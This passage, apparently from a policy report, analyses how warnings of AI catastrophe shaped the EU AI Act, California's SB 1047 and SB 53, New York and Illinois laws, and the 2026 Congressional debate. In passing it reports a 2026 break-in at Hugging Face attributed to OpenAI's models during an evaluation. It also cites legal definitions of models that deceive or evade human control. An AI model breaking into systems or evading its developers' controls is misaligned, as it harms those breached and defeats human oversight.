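Sceptics could point to some of the laboratories' own behaviour. An opinion column in TechCentral.ie noted that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its model Mythos 5.1 before release. It added that Altman, Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had joined a meeting of G20 technology ministers at which the United States promoted a "hands off" approach to regulation. Altman attended only weeks before he endorsed a slower pace, though his attendance doesn't mean he agreed with the hosts.

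Meta's position falls between the laboratories that issue warnings and those who dismiss them. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He apparently wants each company to decide when to wait. Because a developer can delay a model for safety reasons and still reject a general slowdown, a delay alone is weak evidence that its leaders accept the warnings.

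## What the laws took from the warnings

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to pause the training of powerful models, which was the main request of the 2023 pause letter. Governments have acted on some of its smaller requests. The signatories asked for audits, and Illinois will require them from 2028. They asked for watermarks on synthetic content, and California and the EU have legislated for some form of marking. They wanted governments to track large computing facilities, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made owners report such facilities until President Trump revoked it. They also wanted developers held liable for harm, and California's legislature passed a bill imposing a form of liability, but the governor vetoed it.

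This overlap does not prove the letter had an effect. The legal texts are better evidence because their drafters had to define the danger in exact words and numbers.

### The executive order and the EU AI Act

The purpose clause of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction. The warnings influenced a later part of the order, the definition of the models that developers had to report. These included models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, or that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

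Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Securitization theory predicts exceptional measures of this kind, though he used the power only to demand information. Trump revoked the order, which he could do without Congress. Three days later he told officials to review everything they had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

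The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risk covers large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. One of its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that create no duties, mentions "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Governments had endorsed the same words at the Bletchley summit about a month before negotiators agreed on the Act.

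A code of practice published in July 2025 is more specific than the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

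| Measure | Which models or companies | Worst case in the text | Main duties | Highest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Serious risk to security, the economy or public health, with no figures | Report training, security and test results to the government | None in the order | Revoked in January 2025 |
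| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 operations, as a presumption | "Systemic risk", with no figures | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Reasonable care, shutdown, audits, 72-hour reports | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, plus damages | Vetoed in September 2024 |
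| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Published framework, 15-day reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Published framework, 72-hour reports, registration | $1 million, then $3 million | Applies from January 2027 |
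| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in New York, plus annual audits | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### How a compute threshold works

All six measures use a compute threshold, which turns a forecast about future capabilities into a legal trigger. Developers had found that models trained with more computation performed better, by a fairly predictable amount. This suggested that dangerous abilities would appear first in models larger than any that existed. When Biden signed his order, outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his threshold was roughly five times higher. Nobody had shown that a model trained with that much computation would be dangerous, but the duty applied anyway because waiting for proof would have defeated its purpose. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer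 as soon as it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" that much computing power.

A developer can do the calculation before training begins. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short fragments of text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

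6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The training compute for Meta's model was almost four times the EU threshold, so the EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The three American state laws do not cover it because their threshold is more than twice as high as the compute Meta used. If Meta had trained the model on 42 trillion tokens, it would have exceeded the American threshold too.

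SB 1047 added a cost test, which would have made its coverage depend on the price of chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, enough for the bill to cover the model. If the rent fell to $1 an hour, training an identical model would cost about $69 million, and the bill would not cover it. SB 53 replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue.

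Critics call compute a poor proxy for danger, partly because the relationship between the two keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first required 10^26 operations would require 10^25 about 27 months later, and a model that had it would fall outside the state laws. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, or improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each problem. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computation used to run the finished model. A small model trained on biological data may also be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. Biden's order set a separate, lower threshold for such models, which the state laws lack.

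Defenders of compute thresholds usually say that a threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. A company can calculate compute in advance, and the threshold spares university laboratories and start-ups from rules meant for a few large developers. SB 53 partly addresses the criticism. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, officials reviewing the definitions each year must consider whether developers can tell beforehand if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it.

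The alternative is to test what a model can do. Trump chose this approach in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The order uses a classified benchmarking process to determine whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. Such a test measures the danger more directly, but a developer can't know the result before training, and outsiders can't check a classified benchmark. These drawbacks matter less because the scheme is voluntary. It encourages developers to give the government access to a model 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

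### The case for and against SB 1047

California's legislators received the warning about extinction in an analysis for a June 2024 hearing. The analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), begins with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies describing dangers up to "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The bill was milder than the letter. Its findings, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction. Its definition of critical harm did cover a model that acted with limited human oversight and caused mass casualties.

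Opponents said that speculative fears had produced the bill. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley told Reason that it "almost seems like science fiction", and wanted a narrower law about near-term harms. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, objected that it regulated the technology instead of its applications. This objection is central to the disagreement. A law should target users such as hospitals and employers if AI is dangerous mainly because of how people use it, but it has to cover developers if a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in itself, perhaps even before release.

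Supporters of SB 1047 acknowledged in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that models did not yet have the "extreme capabilities" the bill covered. But they argued that models trained in the next couple of years might, so developers should start taking precautions. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises the large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

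The supporters' forecast about cyberattacks has been fairly accurate. Less than two years after they made it, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. But no model is known to have caused harm on the scale the bill described, so Stanley could still say that legislators were preparing for something that had not happened. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who had opposed SB 1047, co-sponsored the proposed ban on superintelligence in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

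### What survived the veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, giving three main reasons in his veto message. He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not distinguish between high-risk and trivial uses of a model, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI systems were heading. He agreed with Wiener, though, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

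Newsom then asked for a report from a group of academics whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that SB 1047 would cripple academic research. The report, released in June 2025, called for transparency and whistleblower protection, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener tried to put its recommendations into law with his next bill, SB 53, according to *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto.

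| Clause | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers must take reasonable care and may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm; the state can sue for damages | No such duty |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully before they start training it | No such duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; an earlier draft had them from 2030 |
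| Published safety plan | Required, and must be good enough to meet the duty of care | Required, without a minimum standard |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees and some contractors and advisers | Adds protection for employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents |

Newsom's veto message explains little of the change from SB 1047 to SB 53. SB 53 still covers only the largest models, regardless of what people use them for, so his first two objections apply to it too. The main change was in what developers have to do. Newsom may have thought that a crude threshold is tolerable in a disclosure law but not in a liability law, because a company wrongly covered by a disclosure law only has to publish some documents. The companies' opposition to strict duties would explain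 the change equally well.

SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains. A developer can also weaken its framework, as Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February 2026, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first serious violation would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

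The definition of an incident also narrowed. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a report whenever a model's autonomous behaviour, "other than at the request of a user", demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53, which he signed, counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It counts deception by a model only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and took place during an evaluation, so it might well have been reportable under SB 1047 but not under SB 53. OpenAI later called for extending SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation, which would close part of this gap.

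SB 53 is closer to the warnings than its predecessor was in how it treats models that companies use internally before anyone outside has seen them. People who fear loss of control worry about such models. Large developers must now send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk, normally every three months, and their frameworks must cover models that get around oversight. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so voters and researchers can't tell whether the assessments are any good.

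### New York and Illinois

New York repeated California's sequence in a single year. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported fines of up to $30 million. The bill's sponsor, Gounardes (2025), defended it by asking parents whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt.

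Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how California's wording replaced much of the text. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fine to $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. Legislators in both states voted for a ban on dangerous releases, but each governor insisted on a law without one, so the warnings had more influence on the legislatures than the final laws suggest.

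The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California's Assembly had passed SB 1047 by a narrower margin, 48 to 16 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, encyclopedia article). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026, which made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois legislators had finished voting in May, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

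Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer pays its auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work, but nobody checks whether the model is safe enough to release. A developer that faithfully followed a weak safety framework could therefore pass its audit. The law firm Akerman compares the Act's approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them.

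Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share one template, and their definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical, so they should not count as three separate decisions to heed the warnings. Copying lets a developer prepare one framework for all three states, but it also means that New York and Illinois legislators could adopt the number 50 without considering where the threshold for a catastrophe should be.

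The New York and Illinois laws leave out some of the warnings' language that appears in California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about catastrophic risks almost word for word but omits its examples, which include loss of control. The Illinois law has no findings at all. All three laws still include a model that evades human control in their definitions of catastrophic risk, so anyone who searched them only for alarming language would underestimate how much of the warnings remains in force.

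### Laws about harm that people have already suffered

Most American AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophe. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Other state measures deal with companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions (ZwillGen, 2025). Congress has passed no law on frontier models. In 2025 it made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

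These laws are often stricter than the laws on catastrophic risk. Someone who publishes an intimate deepfake can go to prison. A family harmed by a companion chatbot that breaks California's rules can sue its operator. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that discriminates in hiring. By contrast, the New York and Illinois frontier laws explicitly give private individuals no right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's. Legislators seem more willing to ban something when they can point to a victim, which fits the message tests in which concrete harms moved people more than extinction did.

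Laws about present harms meet resistance too, as do those prompted by warnings about the distant future. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Legislators have since postponed it, and companies now have until January 2027 to comply with the state's rules on automated decisions.

The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, an Illinois bill from Representative Didech, tried to address present harms and catastrophic risks together. It combined duties to protect children from chatbots with duties for frontier developers. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that concern about children would help pass rules against larger dangers. But SB 315, which Didech later sponsored in the House, contained only the rules for frontier developers, and it passed that chamber with no votes against it.

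### Attempts to bar state laws

Since 2025, Republicans in Washington have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. The House included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that year's budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) suggested that the removal might give state legislation more momentum. An attempt later that year to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill also failed.

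Trump then acted on his own in December 2025 by issuing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It begins by linking American leadership in AI to national security and economic "dominance". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but leave child safety laws alone. The order made no similar exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

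California and Illinois wrote their laws with federal action in mind. California will accept an incident report made under a federal rule if the rule is at least as strict as its own. Illinois offers developers a similar choice, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits. Both states also restrict local regulation, as Trump wants to restrict state regulation. California overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

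Only Congress could replace all these laws at once, and that became "far less likely" when Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Most Democratic proposals would set a federal minimum and let states go further. So companies will probably have to comply with the state laws for some time, although the Justice Department can challenge them in court.

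## How legislators responded in 2023 and in 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, although its members have faced two peaks in warnings about AI catastrophe, one after the open letters of 2023 and another in the summer and autumn of 2026. Comparing the dates of warnings, incidents and bills can rule out some explanations of what members did. For example, a warning can't have shaped the text of a bill that was already written, though it may explain when the sponsors introduced it.

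### The forums of 2023 and the roadmap of 2024

In 2023 senators responded to the warnings mainly by studying the subject. Besides the public hearings, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang attended the first, along with union leaders and critics of the industry. Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. The eighth forum had "guarding against doomsday scenarios" in its title. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

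Schumer and three colleagues published their roadmap in May 2024, calling for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence. They also asked Senate committees to define AGI better, to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and to work out when developers should have to test a model before release. The senators had clearly heard the warnings, but they left it to others to write any law.

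Some members of Congress proposed rules of their own. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal outlined a licensing regime in September 2023. That November, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill on AI research and accountability, which cleared a committee but never became law. Past working groups and committees had produced little beyond "basic proposals and road maps", according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

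This outcome fits Kingdon's theory. Attention peaked before anyone had a finished proposal with broad support, and it faded while senators were still studying the problem. By the time the roadmap came out, almost a year after the extinction statement, IBM, Meta and others were campaigning in Washington against strict rules. No AI model had yet broken into another company's systems, so supporters of regulation had no incident to cite.

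### Three windows in 2026

In 2026 the warnings came close in time to both an incident and an election. The table divides the year's events into three periods. The first begins with the news of the break-in at Hugging Face, the second with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and the third with the midterm elections.

| Window | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
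| | 21 July | OpenAI says its own models were responsible |
| | 23 July | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| | July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for a deliberate pace of development |
| | 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce plans for a bill to ban superintelligence |
| Resignation | 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation and warns that AI could kill everyone |
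| | 9 September | Members of both parties call for new bills, a new agency and a special session |
| | 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on slowing AI development |
| | 14 September | Congress returns from recess, and President Trump rejects new rules |
| | 16 September | Ten House members ask their leaders for urgent votes on AI bills |
| | 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish their bill |
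| | 29 September | Senators say their talks have stalled, and six companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
| Election | 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| | Early December | House members and a senator present three stronger bills on frontier models |

### Bills that appeared within days of the break-in

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the broadest of the summer's bills on frontier models, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Much of its content was written before the break-in. Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, and they filed the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,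 2026). This explains why Crowell & Moring dates the FRONTIER Act to June.

The June draft already required developers to publish plans for reducing catastrophic risk and to submit to independent audits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The sponsors said then that they would formally introduce the bill after collecting comments, so it did not originate as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, although its July date could suggest that. The break-in may have led them to file it sooner.

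The AI Kill Switch Act is more closely connected to the incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act and cited the break-in as a reason. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". CNA's *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, a Reuters report, says this means the model has carried out a risky action its developer did not intend. A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. That maximum is 20 times the one for a violation of California's SB 53.

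Two days is very little time to write such a bill. Lieu and Moran may have started earlier, since they also cited Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had placed under export controls because of their hacking abilities. They may also have saved time by borrowing from California legislation. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, much like SB 1047, and companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI, close to SB 53's figure. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

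The incident seems to have mattered to Lieu. In 2024 he had wanted to know exactly which harm a law would prevent, and OpenAI's disclosure gave him an example.

The employees' letter is harder to connect to either bill. More than 1,100 people inside the industry wanted AI to develop at a deliberate pace, but neither bill set one. The FRONTIER Act came closest. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to PolitiFact's article *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, published by WLRN.

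### Coxon, Amodei and the September rush

Coxon got a much bigger response than the 1,100 employees. He had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and he gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger and other current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action.

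On 9 September alone, Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted urgent talks with China about safeguards and testing. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

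Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told The Wall Street Journal that this was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Senators had heard from Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023, though Silverman may be right about most members. Coxon told members about the beliefs of his recent colleagues. By the time he spoke, some members had already begun to investigate a break-in or write bills about it.

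Amodei gave legislators more specific ideas on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of their progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first of these whatever its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk also endorsed the essay. In 2023, neither Amodei nor Altman signed the letter calling for a pause.

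Trump responded two days later that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The House had four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres.

Senators had slightly more time but made no more progress. Thune, who now led the Republican majority, was revising his 2023 bill with Klobuchar and Cruz. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), but he also blocked a separate bill on testing AI models.

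Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a narrower bill that would require a kill switch controlled by the companies instead of the government. He intended to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He told Semafor that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

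The bill that Sanders and Casar published on 23 September went much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban.

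### The White House accord

On 29 September, while the bills were pending, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an outside auditor assess safety, and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

The White House had also used voluntary promises in 2023, when seven companies agreed to test their models before release. According to the interest account of the warnings, companies offer voluntary codes when binding rules are close. The accord fits this account only loosely. Companies were under pressure from Congress, but Cruz and Klobuchar had just said their committee would not act before the election. Trump also had reason to want an accord, because it let him respond to public concern without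 accepting new regulation.

The administration followed up on its promise. Its "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created in October, told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The deadline makes the promise more specific, but the standard that auditors have to apply will limit how strict they can be.

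### Did the incident or the warnings move Congress?

Coxon's warning had less influence on September's rush of proposals than their timing suggests, because several of them predated his resignation. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill five days before he resigned. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, had met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, the week before to discuss a select committee on AI. On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which they had probably begun writing before the resignation. They cited the Hugging Face incident as their example.

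Coxon's resignation therefore probably had more effect on when members spoke than on what they proposed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the moment in almost the same terms as Kingdon, writing on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that "we intend to use it."

The break-in can't explain the timing by itself either, because it had been public for almost eight weeks when Luna asked for a special session. That week, Hawley told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the break-in, and Blumenthal also wrote to Altman for information. Both senators may have been waiting for details, since METR didn't report until 26 August that about 700 agents took part. Congress was also in recess for much of this time. Still, so many members spoke within three days of Coxon's post that it must have prompted at least some of them.

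Members mostly cited the incident to justify a specific power, such as shutting down a model, and the warnings to argue that Congress should treat AI as urgent. On 16 September, ten House members wrote to their leaders asking for action after "recent incidents", which they called "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". The accompanying press release from Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), gave two reasons for the request: the attack on Hugging Face and the later warnings from AI companies' leaders and researchers.

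The two causes probably reinforced each other, since the earlier warnings made the break-in look like more than ordinary hacking and the break-in made Coxon easier to believe. Separating their effects would require comparing a year with only warnings to a year with only an incident. In 2023 there were only warnings, which led to hearings, forums and a few proposals. There is no comparable year with only an incident, because years of warnings came before July 2026. The models' capabilities and how soon members faced an election, among other things, also differed between 2023 and 2026.

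The content of later bills is a better test of the warnings' influence. An escaped model is a reason to require kill switches and incident reports, but it has little to do with how fast companies improve their models. By December, two House bills included rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and one of the bills would allow limits on the pace of progress. Coxon had accused his former employers of racing to build self-improving systems, and Amodei had asked for a slower pace. Their warnings are the most obvious source of these clauses. Another possible source is Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company told investors in October that Claude did much of its coding and research.

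### The case against acting, and the replies

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought the fears of extinction were overstated. His main argument, in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), was that the United States would lose its lead to China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. He added that companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

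This is a serious objection to a pause that binds only American companies. Sanders and Casar want their new department to seek an international ban, but their domestic pause would start without one. Casar acknowledged that people in the industry and elsewhere objected to this. Khanna replied that the United States urgently needs an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Such an agreement would reduce the problem if China accepted it and kept to it.

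The China argument is much weaker against the other bills. Audits and incident reports require money and time from companies, but they don't stop development. The Trump administration also allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Someone who thinks the race with China is too close to allow safety audits should presumably worry more about these sales.

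Johnson also argued against haste, telling CNN on 13 September that an emergency session would lose the race to China and that legislators shouldn't panic, according to *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Moran, who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". They were probably right that four days was too short to pass a good law. But members had been studying the subject since 2023, and the Senate bill revised one from that year. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a group called Irreplaceable, said that halting frontier development would give Congress time to write careful laws.

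The third objection is about the motives behind the warnings. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Coxon answered that the decision to leave was his own, and the equity he gave up is evidence against a financial motive, though not against a political one. Cruz doubted Coxon but still negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks, so legislators could evidently distrust the person giving a warning and still want some of the rules.

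Casar responded to the idea of self-regulation by saying that no other industry gets to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards with independent testing. Republicans like Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to then consider turning some of them into law. This approach is close to California's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks, and it has the same weakness, because companies would choose the starting point.

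Some Democrats weren't convinced either. One senior House Democrat told Axios anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. Support for a new committee is therefore poor evidence that a member accepts the warnings.

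### What the election was about

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AI was prominent in the campaign, and 56% of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, it is unclear how many of these voters feared superintelligence and how many were worried about something else, such as higher electricity bills.

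Much of the other evidence concerns electricity bills and local disruption. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Large majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reported that communities had complained about data centres' demand for electricity and water and the possible effect on household costs. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor after calling for a pause on new data centres until the state had stricter rules for them. Her proposal would slow down AI companies, but she justified it by the effect of data centres on communities.

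AI was probably not the main reason Democrats won. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit poll that economic issues, which had helped Trump in 2024, hurt his party this time. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argued that opposition to data centres affected key races and that industry-funded committees struggled to turn money into victories. Still, politicians can decide that AI is a popular target without knowing exactly why people voted as they did.

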